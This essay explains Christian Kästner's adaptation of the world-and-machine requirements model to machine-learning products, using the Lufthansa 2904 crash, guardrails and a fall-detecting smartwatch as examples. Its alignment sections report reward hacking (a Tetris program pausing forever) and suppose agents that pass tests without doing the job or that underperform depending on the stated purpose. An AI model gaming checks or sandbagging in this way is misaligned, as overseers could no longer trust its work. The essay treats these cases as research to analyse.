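# Christian Kästner's use of the world-and-machine model for responsible machine learning

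## The world, the machine and the assumptions that connect them

The world-and-machine model is a way of reasoning about software that comes from requirements engineering, the part of software engineering in which developers work out what a product has to achieve before they build it. The model separates what should happen in the world, what the software must do with its inputs and outputs, and what must be true of the world for the software's behaviour to bring about the intended result. Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave, researchers then with AT&T Bell Laboratories, developed it in the 1990s. It is named after Jackson's 1995 paper "The World and the Machine".

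Christian Kästner, a professor of software engineering at Carnegie Mellon University (CMU), applies the model to products that contain machine learning, and has written a blog post on the world, the machine and responsible machine learning. He taught the course "Machine Learning in Production" with Eunsuk Kang, and its spring 2023 slides, CMU's *Gathering Requirements*, list Jackson's paper as required reading. MIT Press published his book of the same name in April 2025. He sets out his version of the model in its chapter on requirements, online as CMU's *Requirements*. He argues there that in almost all discussions of safety, security, fairness and feedback loops, with or without machine learning, wrong assumptions seem a much more pressing problem than coding mistakes.

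### The model of Jackson and Zave

The machine is the software to be built and the computer that runs it. The world, or environment, is the part of reality where people will feel and judge the machine's effects. In *The meaning of requirements*, Jackson (1997) counts the floors, shaft, motor, doors, buttons and passengers as the environment of a lift controller.

The world and the machine can affect each other only through shared phenomena, which are events and states that belong to both. When the controller switches on a lift motor, a single event occurs in both the motor switch and the computer. The state of a floor sensor is both a condition in the shaft and a bit in the computer's memory. When a passenger gives up waiting and leaves, that event belongs only to the world, and the machine has no access to it. Shared phenomena also differ in which side controls them, since the machine turns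 on the motor but only the moving car can change the sensor's state.

Customers usually care about things some distance from this boundary. They want the car to rise to a floor and stop there, but the machine has no direct access to the car's position. Linking what they want to what happens at the boundary requires facts about the world that hold whatever the machine does. In Jackson's example, the sensor at a floor switches on when the rising car is 8.25 inches below it, and the car travels another 8 inches after the motor stops. A machine that cuts the motor when the sensor switches on will therefore stop the car a quarter of an inch below the floor. If the car coasted for 12 inches instead, the same correct program would stop it 3.75 inches above the floor.

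Jackson writes the relationship as E, S ⊢ R, meaning that the requirement (R) can be deduced from the facts about the environment (E) and the specification of the machine (S). He insists that this is an entailment and not an "if … then" claim, which would be one more statement about lifts for somebody to check. The deduction should need no knowledge of lifts beyond what E already contains. E also has to describe the world as it will be once the machine is running. Jackson warns that traffic patterns and human habits are notoriously hard to predict, and that a failed prediction makes E false.

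Software alone cannot meet some requirements. For example, a customer may want a lift controller to cancel a passenger's request if that passenger gets out early. Ordinary lift equipment doesn't detect who pressed which button or who left, so no program can do this without changes to the lift itself.

Jackson and Zave (1995), in *Deriving Specifications from Requirements*, show how to get from a wish to something a programmer can build. Their example is a coin-operated turnstile at a zoo. The machine receives a signal for each coin and each push on the barrier, and it can send signals to lock and unlock. It receives no signal when a visitor actually gets through. The customer's main requirement is that entries should never exceed payments. To serve as a specification, a requirement must pass three tests:

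- It mentions only shared phenomena.
- It constrains only events that the machine controls.
- Its conditions refer to the past and never to the future.

The zoo's requirement fails the tests because it mentions entries. A rule forcing visitors to insert coins would also fail, because visitors control the coins. But every entry follows a push, and nobody can push a locked barrier, so the machine only needs to lock the barrier whenever the number of pushes equals the number of coins, provided the lock engages before the next visitor can push. That rule passes all three tests. It is still a statement about the zoo, because coins, pushes and locks are events there as well as in the computer. Jackson and Zave call a specification a restricted kind of requirement because it describes the same world, but only in terms that the machine can act on.

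According to Zave, the framework matured in "Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering" (1997). She and Jackson then worked with Carl and Elsa Gunter to condense it into "A Reference Model for Requirements and Specifications" (2000).

### Kästner's four parts and two formulas

Kästner's version in the CMU chapter has four parts. A system requirement (REQ) describes what should happen in the world, in terms of the world alone. A specification (SPEC) describes what a software component must do, in terms of input data and output data. An assumption (ASM) links the two vocabularies, for example by equating a sensor reading with the position of a lift. The implementation (IMPL) is the code or learned model that actually runs. Two formulas connect them:

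ASM ∧ SPEC ⊨ REQ

IMPL ⊨ SPEC

The assumptions and the specification together entail the requirement, so the requirement is met whenever the assumptions are true and the software behaves as specified. The implementation entails the specification, which means the running software does only what the specification permits.

If an assumption is false, the deduction remains valid but no longer guarantees anything about the world. A team can therefore check the logic, test the code thoroughly and still ship a product that fails. Van Lamsweerde, in *From Worlds to Machines*, a tribute to Jackson's work, gives the example of a car that releases its handbrake when the engine speed rises, on the assumption that the driver wants to pull away. On a hot day the air conditioner also raises the engine speed, so the handbrake can release when the driver wants to stay put. Van Lamsweerde's formula, {SPEC,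 ASM, DOM} ⊨ Req, has a separate term for properties that hold by natural law (DOM). Kästner has no such category, so he includes both laws of physics and expectations about users in ASM.

The wording of SPEC also differs from the original. Jackson and Zave write specifications in terms of shared phenomena, and the 2023 CMU slides still use this approach. In the book, Kästner writes them in terms of input and output data, which he treats as concepts of the software world, and he places sensors, actuators and people between the data and the real world. His specifications are thus no longer a kind of requirement, because the two share no vocabulary. His version resembles the four-variable model of David Parnas and colleagues, which van Lamsweerde also describes and in which software variables are only "images" of quantities in the environment.

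The difference has a small practical effect. For Jackson and Zave, developers decide whether a signal is dependable enough to count as shared; if the delay on a cable matters, the cable becomes part of the environment. In Kästner's wording, every reading is indirect, so we always need an assumption to link it to what it represents. This suits products whose inputs are photographs, clicks or location data.

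Kästner lists five places where the argument can break. He illustrates them with a smartwatch that detects falls, but the turnstile will do as well:

1. REQ is wrong. The developers demand one coin before each entry, and a teacher who has paid for a whole class in advance cannot get the children in.
2. ASM is incorrect, unrealistic, missing or no longer true. Two visitors squeeze through on one push.
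3. SPEC is wrong. It contains no rule for unlocking the barrier after a coin.
4. The parts contradict each other or do not add up. The developers know that lock signals sometimes get lost, but SPEC has no rule for sending them again.
5. IMPL departs from SPEC. A programming error makes the coin counter skip.

Kästner writes in the CMU chapter that software engineers give most of their attention to implementation mistakes, for which they have plenty of testing tools. He observes, without giving figures, that assumptions matter more. The CMU slides cite a 2007 US National Research Council investigation which found that bugs in code account for only 3 per cent of fatal software accidents, while most failures come from poorly understood requirements or usability problems. This supports his view that implementation mistakes matter less, but the investigation does not separate wrong requirements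 from wrong assumptions, and it dates from well before machine learning was common in products.

### Lufthansa Flight 2904

Kästner's main worked example is an aircraft accident that involved no machine learning. On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy rain, ran off the end of the runway and hit an embankment. Two of the 70 people on board died. For several seconds after touchdown, the pilots had been unable to engage the thrust reversers, which slow the aircraft by directing engine thrust forward.

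In the CMU chapter, REQ is that the thrust reversers must not engage while the plane is in the air. The software cannot detect this directly, so the designers relied on sensors. They assumed (ASM) that the plane is on the ground if each landing gear carries at least 6.3 tons or the wheels turn faster than 72 knots. SPEC required the software to block the reversers unless one of those conditions held. At Warsaw, the wheels aquaplaned (slid on a film of water) and turned too slowly, while the wind kept the weight off one landing gear, so the software blocked the reversers as specified. Kästner concludes that REQ was good, that IMPL matched SPEC, and that the fault was in ASM.

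Van Lamsweerde traces the example to a book that Jackson published in 1995, and states the suspect belief as "the plane wheels are turning iff the plane is moving on the runway" ("iff" means "if and only if"). However, the official Polish accident report, which Peter Ladkin transcribed for the University of Bielefeld (1996), gives different conditions for different braking devices. So does *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence* (1996) by Clive Leyman, who had worked on the A320's landing gear as a chief engineer at British Aerospace. The two accounts disagree.

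| Device | Polish report, University of Bielefeld text | Leyman | Kästner's chapter, CMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thrust reversers | Both main shock absorbers compressed, at 6.3 tonnes or more each | Both main wheels on the ground, or one on the ground and wheel speed of at least 72 knots | At least 6.3 tons on each gear, or wheel speed above 72 knots |
| Ground spoilers (wing panels that destroy lift) | Both shock absorbers compressed, or wheel speed above 72 knots on both main gears | Same as for the reversers | Not covered |
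| Wheel brakes | Wheel speed above 80 per cent of a computed reference speed | Same as in the Polish report | Not covered |

If the Polish investigators are right, Kästner applies the spoilers' rule to the reversers, and wheel speed, and therefore aquaplaning, would not have directly affected whether the reversers were blocked. Leyman's account is closer to Kästner's book. The official report deserves more weight, because it states the reverser rule in both its description of the aircraft and its findings, and Leyman wrote that he was not questioning those findings. In both accounts, the reversers stayed locked because the left shock absorber did not compress.

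According to the flight recorder, the right landing gear touched down 770 metres along a 2,800-metre runway. Four seconds later the crew had set the reverser levers to full. The recorder did not register the left gear's touchdown until nine seconds after first contact, at 1,525 metres, and the reversers took another five seconds to reach full effect. The aircraft left the runway at 72 knots.

The wind caused only part of the delay. The pilots had banked the plane to counter a crosswind, so one side touched down first. The plane was also moving so fast that, by Leyman's estimate, its wings were still carrying 49.5 of its roughly 59 tonnes when the nose wheel came down. That left 9.3 tonnes on the wheels, but it took about 12.5 to compress both shock absorbers. Even if the plane had landed level, the delay would have been about four seconds.

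The sensor rule also depended on an assumption about how fast pilots would fly. Leyman calculated that the logic would work up to 23 knots above the normal approach speed. Airbus's manual allowed 15 knots extra and Lufthansa's allowed 20, which left a margin of three knots in gusty weather. This crew came in 29 knots above the normal speed. Van Lamsweerde would call the speed limit an expectation, meaning a rule for people that the software cannot enforce. This case illustrates Kästner's thesis better than the example in his book, because two companies' manuals gave different numbers for the same assumption.

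The Polish investigators, however, gave the official cause as the crew's "incorrect decisions and actions", not the braking logic. The crew had accepted a tailwind well above the 10-knot limit and continued a landing that they could still have abandoned. The investigators listed design features that limited the use of the brakes, and missing information in the operations manual about longer landing distances, as further influences on the crew's actions. Leyman's calculations show why it is hard to blame a single cause. Under the actual conditions the aircraft needed 3,160 metres to stop, and he put the available length at 2,830. Prompt braking alone would have cut the distance to 2,745 metres, and keeping the airspeed to 20 knots over normal would have cut it to 2,700.

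### Requirement or assumption

Kästner's conclusion that only ASM was wrong conflicts with his own wording. REQ, as he states it, forbids reverse thrust in the air, and the aircraft complied with that throughout the landing. ASM, as he states it, is that the plane is on the ground if the sensors pass their thresholds, which was also true at Warsaw. The converse, that a plane on the ground will make the sensors pass their thresholds, was false, but the stated requirement does not need it. On a literal reading, ASM held, SPEC was adequate, IMPL was correct and REQ was satisfied, even though the plane ran off the runway.

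The landing failed to meet a requirement that the example omits, which is that reverse thrust must be available when the plane is on the ground. The CMU slides include it by requiring that reverse thrust be enabled "if and only if plane is on the ground". With that wording, the landing did violate REQ through a false assumption, as Kästner says. Writing down the availability requirement matters, even if any engineer would take it for granted, because meeting it can make it harder to prevent reverse thrust in flight. A lower weight threshold would release the reversers sooner after a light touchdown but would also make it easier for them to open in flight, and designers who write down only the prohibition never have to weigh those risks.

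Whether a fault counts as REQ or ASM therefore depends partly on how the requirement is phrased. Ladkin (1996) recalls suggesting in an earlier note that the crash may have involved a failure of requirements specification. The fault could also lie in SPEC. Leyman notes that the later Airbus A330 and A340 needed only one main landing gear and the nose gear on the ground to start the braking sequence, and by his figures that rule could have prevented the accident. Anyone prompted by Kästner's general claim to count how often assumptions are at fault must first settle who writes the requirement and in how much detail.

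## What changes when a component is learned from data

Checking IMPL ⊨ SPEC requires knowing which outputs the specification permits. In the introduction to *Machine Learning in Production* (2025), Kästner compares two functions to show why this is hard for a model whose behaviour is learned from examples.

The description of compute_deductions, a function in a tax program, names the inputs (a customer's adjusted gross income and expenses), requires the income to be positive, and cites the part of the US tax code that contains the rules. A programmer can write the function from this description, a tester can work out the right answer for any customer, and colleagues can use the function without seeing its code.

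The function transcribe takes an audio file and is described only as "Return the text spoken within the audio file." Anyone can transcribe a single clear recording, but nobody can write down a rule that turns every possible recording into the right text, so the developers trained a model. Testers can only run the model on recordings for which they already have transcripts and count its mistakes. This measures how often the model is right on that data, but whether that is good enough depends on the product. A researcher searching through interviews can tolerate some wrong words that would be dangerous in a patient's medical record.

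Tests of ordinary code also cover only a sample of inputs, but a failed test of compute_deductions reveals a bug to fix. Everyone expects transcribe to fail sometimes. Lavazza and Morasca (2021), in *Understanding and Modeling AI-Intensive System Development*, express this difference in Jackson's notation. The data that developers hold is a small part of what the environment could produce. Even within that data, the requirement follows from the model's specification for some inputs and fails for others. Lavazza and Morasca argue that in conventional software the failing inputs come from errors in the specification or the code, whereas for a learned model they are "an intrinsic, unavoidable characteristic". Developers therefore pick the model that fails on the fewest inputs. They can't just aim for zero failures on the data they have, because a system that achieves this is easy to build but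 often fails on new inputs.

### Specifying a model by its error rate

In *Requirements Engineering for Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Daniel Berry, a computer scientist at the University of Waterloo, proposes that a learned component can still have a specification, consisting of measures of performance, acceptable values for those measures, and the facts about the context that explain why those values are acceptable.

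In Berry's example, an AI searches 1,000 images for stop signs, which appear in 200 of them. It returns 400 images, of which 190 show a stop sign. Its recall, the share of the stop-sign images that it found, is 190/200, or 95 per cent. Its precision, the share of the returned images that show a stop sign, is 190/400, or 47.5 per cent. If people are collecting images to train another model, the low precision hardly matters, because they can discard the wrong images after looking through 400 instead of 1,000. In a self-driving car, the same AI would brake for signs that don't exist and could cause rear-end collisions. Berry suggests that the car's recall and precision should at least match what humans achieve, which he guesses is about 99 per cent.

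With numbers like these in SPEC, testers can again check whether IMPL satisfies it, though by measurement rather than proof. The difficulty then moves to the other formula, ASM ∧ SPEC ⊨ REQ. Suppose REQ is that the car stops at every stop sign. A SPEC that requires the detector to find every sign would support REQ, but no model will satisfy it. If SPEC requires only 99 per cent of signs, a model might satisfy it, but REQ no longer follows. Berry avoids this problem by weakening the requirement so that the AI must find stop signs "as well as a human would". Even that follows only if the test images are representative of the roads where people will drive the car.

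### The model as an unreliable component

Kästner's solution is to get the missing support from the rest of the product. He advises designers to treat the model as an unreliable component and assume that any prediction may be wrong for reasons they cannot foresee. His book's chapter *Planning for Mistakes* applies this to a driverless train like those of London's Docklands Light Railway. In the example, the train uses a model to detect obstacles in camera images.

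The designers begin with what the whole train must do. Kaestner and Vasilescu's autumn 2025 lecture, *Planning for Mistakes*, gives three requirements, none of which mentions the model: the train shall not collide with obstacles, depart before all doors are closed, or trap people between the doors.

Next, the designers ask how the model might fail and what would happen if it did. A detector could be right 99.99 per cent of the time and still miss every wheelchair user, if wheelchair users appear in no more than one image in 10,000. Engineers can treat steel axle failures as largely independent random events and calculate how much a spare axle helps. But a model's mistakes cluster around particular kinds of input, and it will usually make the same mistake each time it gets the same image. Models trained on the same data also tend to share mistakes, so adding a second detector may help very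 little.

The designers then add protection that works whatever the model predicts. A fence keeps most people off the track. Platform doors open only when a train is in the station, which keeps passengers, including those in wheelchairs, from falling in front of it. Pressure sensors in the train's doors stop them from closing on someone the camera has missed. Kästner calls such measures guardrails. They restore much of the precision the model lacks, because an engineer can write an exact SPEC for a platform door. The argument for REQ then rests on that SPEC and on assumptions about the world, for example that nobody climbs the fence.

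People can also check the model's decisions. If an obstacle ahead doesn't move within twenty seconds, the train could ask a remote operator what to do. The chapter warns that people who get too many such requests start dismissing them, and that humans are often bad at monitoring machines. Designers can also make some actions reversible. A user can reset a smart thermostat, and a seller blocked by a fraud detector can appeal to a human reviewer. But nobody can undo a fatal collision, so reversibility helps the train only with minor errors.

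This approach works much better for preventing harmful actions than for making the product do its job. The fence and platform doors protect people when the detector misses them, but they don't help when it reports an obstacle that isn't there. The chapter mentions that an attacker could stop the train with a sticker that the model mistakes for an obstacle. Punctuality therefore still depends on the model. The A320's designers similarly had to make reverse thrust available on the ground as well as prevent it in the air. The problem is even harder for the transcription service, because a guardrail against a wrongly transcribed diagnosis would need another way to determine what the doctor said. Kästner admits that wrong predictions are usually hard to detect directly, "otherwise we might not need the prediction in the first place".

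### Why a more reliable model may not be safer

In the chapter *Safety*, Kästner argues that safety is a property of the whole system and that neither software nor a learned model can be unsafe by itself. A model causes harm only when a device or a person acts on its output. Reliability, by contrast, describes how often a component meets its specification.

Kästner borrows an example from Nancy Leveson, a safety engineering researcher, to show that a more reliable system is not always safer. Thicker walls make a tank of flammable gas more reliable because it is less likely to burst. But if it does burst, the pressure may be much higher and the explosion worse. A valve that releases gas when the pressure gets too high can make even a tank with thinner walls safer. Similarly, the chapter *From Models to Systems* describes a toaster that uses machine learning to decide how long to toast bread.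 A better model would burn less toast, but a cheap thermal fuse prevents a kitchen fire by cutting the power when the toaster overheats.

Berry's stop-sign example supports Kästner, because the same error rate is harmless in one product and dangerous in another. Reliability still matters. In a car, a human has no time to check each detection, so safety depends heavily on the error rate. Kästner agrees that accuracy is worth improving, but objects to projects that only improve accuracy.

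He makes the same objection to research on robustness, which asks whether small changes to an input change the prediction. His chapter defines it as:

∀x, x′. d(x, x′) < ε ⇒ f(x) = f(x′)

Here f is the model, x and x′ are inputs, d measures how different they are, and ε is the largest difference that should not matter. If two images differ by less than ε, the model should give them the same label. For a traffic-sign detector, d might measure blur from rain on the lens or the tilt of a sign. Engineers have to decide which changes d should measure.

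No useful model satisfies the formula for all inputs. If we turn a picture of a stop sign into a picture of a speed-limit sign in tiny steps, the label must change at some point, and the images on either side of it violate the formula. Engineers therefore test robustness around particular inputs. A product could run such a test while operating and switch to a backup when a prediction is not robust, but Kästner notes that the methods that give firm answers often take as much computation as several thousand ordinary predictions.

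The formula also does not include the correct answer. A detector that labels a wheelchair user as empty track, and keeps doing so when the image is slightly blurred or tilted, is robust in that case. Robustness is therefore at most a measure of reliability, and even a robust and correct prediction does not show that the brakes work.

### Can the formulas survive without a precise SPEC?

A logical entailment needs precise statements on both sides. If nobody can say exactly what a learned model should output, it seems nobody can use SPEC to deduce anything about the world, and Kästner's formulas would be little more than metaphors.

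Kästner replies in *Machine Learning in Production* that software engineers have rarely had precise specifications anyway. They routinely work from missing, incomplete or vague descriptions, and compensate by talking to other teams and testing a lot. They also have long experience of building safe systems from unreliable parts. He thinks machine learning may push them further in this direction, but that they already have practices for dealing with it.

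I think this is a good defence of the method, but a weaker one of the logic.

Two programmers who disagree about compute_deductions can settle it by reading the tax code, but the developers of transcribe have no equivalent reference. Experience with unreliable hardware only partly applies, because hardware engineers can often assume that failures are independent, and Kästner warns that a model's mistakes are not. The argument that the system meets a requirement is still a strict deduction when guardrails alone can secure that requirement. For other requirements, a team relies on measured error rates and a judgement about how much risk is acceptable.

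Other researchers have kept the formula despite this problem. *From Failure to Alignment* (2026) starts from the same formula and proposes REAL, a requirements framework for machine learning systems. Berry holds that the formula was always partly empirical, because its assumptions and requirements are about the real world. With a learned model, he argues, SPEC becomes empirical too, since it includes the training data. He also credits Kästner with observing that preparing training data is closer to requirements engineering than to implementation.

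### Alignment as a requirements problem

The alignment problem is the difficulty of giving an AI an objective that matches what people want. In *Safety* (last updated June 2024), Kästner calls this a problem of specifying the right requirements. For example, a delivery robot whose objective is to reach its destination fast may endanger cyclists because nobody included their safety in the objective. He also describes reward hacking, in which an AI exploits a loophole in its objective. One Tetris program learned to pause the game forever to avoid losing. In the terms of his model, the objective serves as SPEC, and the AI satisfies SPEC while violating REQ.

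Kästner writes that alignment is not usually a serious safety concern for the products his book covers, but he advises developers to look for badly chosen objectives in any product that uses machine learning. He expects the problem to get worse as AI systems gain autonomy, and thinks it might pose existential risks if anyone builds artificial general intelligence. Kaindl and Ferdigg, in *Towards Requirements Engineering for Superintelligence Safety*, also treat the danger from superhuman AI as a problem of defining and communicating goals. Slides for the CMU course's *Safety* lecture, apparently from December 2024, equate alignment with a requirements problem but add that more requirements engineering is unlikely to be the only solution.

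Suppose an AI agent, a model that plans and carries out its own steps, has to write a program that passes a set of tests. If the program passes without doing the job, the tests were a poor SPEC for what people wanted (REQ), and better requirements could help. Now suppose an agent does worse work whenever the same task comes with a different stated purpose. SPEC and REQ are identical in both versions, so a gap between them could not explain the difference. We could still call the agent an unreliable component, but we could not infer from a test with one stated purpose how it would perform with another. Either fault could occur in ordinary commercial software, so Kästner's 2024 view that alignment rarely matters for such products depends on how much autonomy their models have.

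### Putting the specification outside the agent

Kästner's more recent work on agents focuses on limiting what they can do. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026), which he co-wrote, considers an agent that resolves clashes in a user's calendar and can list events, change them and send emails. When a medical appointment clashes with a work meeting, the agent moves the meeting and reveals the reason to the user's colleagues.

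One requirement is that emails about a change must not contain private information unless the user has authorised it. Doshi and colleagues turn this into an exact rule about data rather than relying on a second model to check each email, which might not flag a sensitive appointment title. Under the rule, all details of an event must be kept private from anyone who isn't attending it, anything derived from those details is at least as private, and no email may contain data that must be kept private from its recipient. Separate software would check every action against the rule before the agent could carry it out, and would then allow the action, block it, require a further step or ask the user.

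The researchers tested a formal model of this design with Alloy, a tool that searches every possible sequence of steps up to a fixed length. Alloy quickly found sequences that leaked private data when the rules were absent, but found none when they were in place. The rules still allowed harmless sequences, such as moving an event and notifying the participants. The guarantee depends on correct labels for the data and the tools, and the researchers acknowledge that these labels would be hard to trust if agents could pick tools from an open market. They had not yet built the software that would enforce the rules in a real agent.

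The proposal covers only agents with narrow tasks, because precise safety requirements are difficult to state for a general-purpose agent. Even for a narrow task, rules about data and tools can stop an agent from leaking a diagnosis, but they cannot make it do good work. For example, an agent could obey every rule and still move every meeting to an unreasonable hour.

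## How wrong assumptions cause harm and how to find them

Even the exact rules that Doshi and colleagues propose for AI agents protect people only if somebody has labelled the data correctly. The software cannot ensure that the labels are correct, so their correctness is an assumption. Kästner's central claim is that wrong assumptions seem a much more pressing problem than coding mistakes.

### The smartwatch

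He develops the claim with a smartwatch for elderly people, which uses motion sensors to detect a fall and calls for help through the wearer's phone. In his notation, the product looks roughly like this:

- REQ: A wearer who falls gets help.
- SPEC: The model outputs "fall detected" when the sensor data resemble the falls in its training data. Thirty seconds later the controller outputs a command to call emergency responders, unless the user has pressed "I'm fine".
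- ASM: The wearer has the watch on and keeps it charged. The sensors capture its movement correctly. People press "I'm fine" only when they are fine. The call gets through, and responders come.

Some people are embarrassed about falling and will press the button while they are still on the floor. They get no help, although the software has done what SPEC requires. The system also records a false alarm, and if the company trains its next model on such records, the model learns that this pattern of movement is not a fall. It may then fail to react when another user falls in the same way and cannot get up.

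The training data can also be wrong from the start. Suppose the developers recorded falls in one network of senior homes and assumed that these falls were representative of all future customers. Customers who live in their own homes may have plush carpets, which change the acceleration that the watch measures. Kästner lists this under drift, but the world may not have changed, because the carpets may already have been there when the developers collected their data. A team that looks only for changes after the launch would miss the problem, because the incoming data would differ from the training data in the same way from the first day on.

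He also describes an attack he calls "maybe far-fetched", in which somebody shakes the watch on its sleeping owner's nightstand and triggers an emergency call. The attack violates the design assumption that the watch moves only when the right person is wearing it.

An online shop that recommends products has similar problems. Its REQ is to rank highly the products that many customers like, and its developers assume that past reviews are honest and come from a representative sample of customers. Sellers can break the honesty assumption by posting fake praise for their own products, and hostile groups can break it by posting many bad reviews. Even honest reviews from two years ago may not reflect what customers want now, which is drift in the strict sense. Tests against SPEC would not reveal these problems, because the program processes fake and outdated reviews exactly as SPEC requires for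 genuine, recent ones.

### How much can one assumption matter?

Suppose, using invented figures, that people are wearing the watch in 90 per cent of falls, the model detects 95 per cent of those falls, 98 per cent of the resulting calls connect, and responders come after 97 per cent of the connected calls. Help then arrives in 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.98 × 0.97 of all falls, or about 81 per cent.

| Invented case | Watch worn | Fall detected | Call connects | Responders come | Help arrives |
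|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 90% | 95% | 98% | 97% | about 81% |
| Perfect model | 90% | 100% | 98% | 97% | about 86% |
| Watch always worn | 100% | 95% | 98% | 97% | about 90% |

With these numbers, a more comfortable strap could save more people than a perfect model. But if people wore the watch in 99 per cent of falls and the model detected only 80 per cent, a perfect model would raise the total from 75 to 94 per cent, while a watch that is always worn would raise it only to 76. The calculation doesn't show which step is usually the weakest, but it does give a reason to estimate every step before deciding what to improve.

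Multiplying the figures also assumes that the failures are independent. A storm can both make people slip and bring down the phone network, so that fewer calls connect after falls than on an ordinary day. Kästner warns that a model's mistakes are usually not random. A model that detects 95 per cent of falls might catch every fall on a hard floor and none on plush carpet. Someone with plush carpet throughout the house would then get no automatic help.

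The carpet case also shows that the two kinds of fault are hard to separate. A missed fall on carpet counts as a model fault in the table, but Kästner attributes it to a wrong assumption about the training data.

### Finding the assumptions

Developers can look for many wrong assumptions before they build the product. Kästner advises them to begin by writing their assumptions down, which he thinks is sometimes enough to expose a bad one. For example, most people would have doubts if they had to write "all reviews are honest."

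To find less obvious assumptions, developers can draw a fault tree, a diagram that traces a harmful event back to its possible causes. Engineers readily include bugs and wrong predictions, and Kästner recommends adding violated assumptions too. For example, a train door might trap a passenger because the lighting was too poor for the camera, or because an operator was careless when overriding the safety system.

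Experts can then judge whether the list is realistic and complete. Emergency responders might point out that they would need a contract before responding to automated calls. Somebody who understands machine learning should object to an assumption that the training data is unbiased and representative.

Experiments can answer some of the remaining questions, such as whether motion sensors can detect falls accurately and how long an emergency team takes to arrive. Developers can also test the product before they have a model by running a "Wizard of Oz" experiment, in which a person watches the test user on video and sends the messages that the watch would send. This shows how people respond to the prompts, but volunteers who fall onto a mat on purpose have little reason to feel embarrassed, so they may respond differently from people who fall by accident.

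The team should also record its assumptions. Kästner's sample requirements document lists a stable Bluetooth connection as a hardware assumption, and makes users responsible for keeping their emergency contacts up to date. Recording this responsibility won't make users fulfil it, but the team will know what to check. Because assumptions can stop being true, he suggests monitoring them after release where possible. For the watch, the team could track how many hours a day people wear it.

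### Choosing a repair

When an assumption fails, the team can add sensors, change the specification, weaken the requirement or change the world outside the software. An extra sensor could check that the right person is wearing the watch. A revised specification could give old reviews less weight, or replace "I'm fine" with separate buttons for "I did not fall" and "I do not need help right now". Embarrassed wearers could then refuse help without corrupting the training data, but the change would not get help to those who need it.

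Weakening REQ means promising less. The shop might promise to show the products with the best recent ratings from verified buyers, which it can measure, instead of the products that customers like most. Kästner considers this weaker promise more honest about what the system can achieve. Accepting reviews only from buyers makes the assumption that reviews are honest more likely to hold, because someone who wants to post a fake review has to buy the product first.

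On changes outside the software, Kästner quotes Jackson's remark that development often involves "not just engineering in the world, but also engineering of the world". A company could train emergency responders to deal with automated calls or sign the necessary contract, and no change to the model would achieve the same thing.

*From Failure to Alignment* compares several repairs on one product, a simulated car that uses a camera model to brake for pedestrians. The original model consistently failed to detect children with enough confidence to make the car brake. The researchers tried the following:

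- A larger model scored 17 per cent higher on a standard accuracy measure but took 28 per cent longer per image, so the car still braked too late at short distances.
- Retraining on 1,000 labelled examples of child pedestrians cut collisions in the scenarios that had failed from 100 per cent to zero in normal weather.
- Retraining on only 50 examples of failures made almost no difference.
- Leaving the model alone but braking partially from 30 per cent confidence, and fully above 85 per cent, reduced collisions with children to 2 in 25 runs.

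The last repair resembles a guardrail, because it makes the car safer without improving the model. A few simulated runs of a simplified system don't show which repair would work best in a real car, but they do show that a more accurate component can leave the requirement unmet.

The framework also lets a team revise its assumptions, for example by declaring extreme fog to be outside the conditions it designed the car for. This can make ASM ∧ SPEC ⊨ REQ formally valid again, but it doesn't make a pedestrian in the fog any safer unless something keeps the car off the road in that weather.

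### What the interviews show

Kästner's chapter supports the central claim with examples rather than counts. He chose the examples to teach the idea, so we should expect them to fit it.

More systematic evidence comes from *Collaboration Challenges in Building ML-Enabled Systems* (2022), which he co-wrote with Nahar, Zhou and others. They interviewed 45 practitioners from 28 organisations, only six of which were big technology companies. About half of the interviewees worked mainly on machine learning, and all were involved in products that were already in use or planned for release.

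In 13 of the organisations, developers built the model first and the product around it later. Model teams often received some data and a request for high accuracy, with little explanation of what the product was for. One project manager wanted to promise no false positives. Requirements other than accuracy mostly concerned privacy and data security, and only two interviewees from model teams had received fairness requirements.

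Unstated assumptions caused trouble between teams. When one organisation gave several labelling companies the same specification, the companies disagreed widely about the labels because it was unclear. Elsewhere, a product team and a model team expected different inputs and found this out only late in the project, after a lot of back and forth. Data sources also changed without notice, which surprised model teams that "make but do not check assumptions about the data". Most model teams knew that drift was possible, but only 11 of the 28 organisations collected any telemetry (data about how the product behaves in use).

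This is good evidence that teams leave assumptions unstated and unchecked, but much weaker evidence that assumptions do more harm than coding mistakes. Nahar and colleagues asked about collaboration between data scientists and software engineers, a subject likely to bring up misunderstandings, and they did not measure harm to users. Many interviewees also complained about poor code. The researchers spoke to few managers and no clients, and they caution against generalising beyond the kinds of people they interviewed.

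A better test would be to agree on how to classify cases like the carpet, then count the causes of a sample of real failures.

### Can anyone list all the assumptions?

The watch works only if nobody has stolen the phone, the responders can get through the front door, and endlessly many other assumptions hold. A team could fill many pages with these assumptions and still leave out one that proves wrong and leads to somebody's death.

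Kästner acknowledges that fault trees are "never really complete" and that none of the methods he recommends guarantees that a team will anticipate every failure. He argues that a structured attempt is still better than unstructured brainstorming or no analysis. He also thinks effort should match risk. Developers of a low-risk product can take minimal notes and learn from early users, but a team needs a more careful analysis if wrong predictions could hurt people or if someone has a motive to attack the system.

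This advice is hard to follow because a team has to judge the risk before it knows which assumptions are doubtful. Kästner warns that seemingly harmless apps can cause stress, financial loss or discrimination. Teams could reduce this problem, but not remove it, by doing a quick analysis of every product and a deeper one if they find something worrying.

The formula helps somewhat with the endless list of assumptions, because an assumption belongs on it only if REQ no longer follows from SPEC without that assumption. The list may still be long, but the team has a reason for each entry and knows which requirement is at risk if the entry is false.

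Practitioners don't seem to work this way. *Talking About the Assumption in the Room* (Mothilal, Lalani and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 22 people who work with machine learning. It treats an assumption as a premise that supports a conclusion, and it found that practitioners often write down the premise without the conclusion. Many looked for assumptions only after a surprise. One technical lead described going back to check the data when a model performed better than expected. A few interviewees had seen teams use "assumptions trackers", but one of them said these mostly collected simple descriptions and rarely recorded why an assumption was necessary or what it implied for the project.

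A list of assumptions can therefore be of little use. Neither Kästner's chapter nor the study by Mothilal and colleagues compares the products of teams that list their assumptions with those of teams that don't, so the benefit of listing them is plausible but unmeasured.

### Drawing assumptions as causal graphs

Heyn, Mao and colleagues (2025) propose in *Causal Models in Requirement Specifications for Machine Learning* that engineers replace some of these loose statements with causal graphs, in which arrows run from causes to effects. A missing arrow is also an assumption, because it means that one thing has no direct effect on another. Engineers can then use standard mathematical rules to work out which variables the training data must contain to keep the model from learning a misleading correlation.

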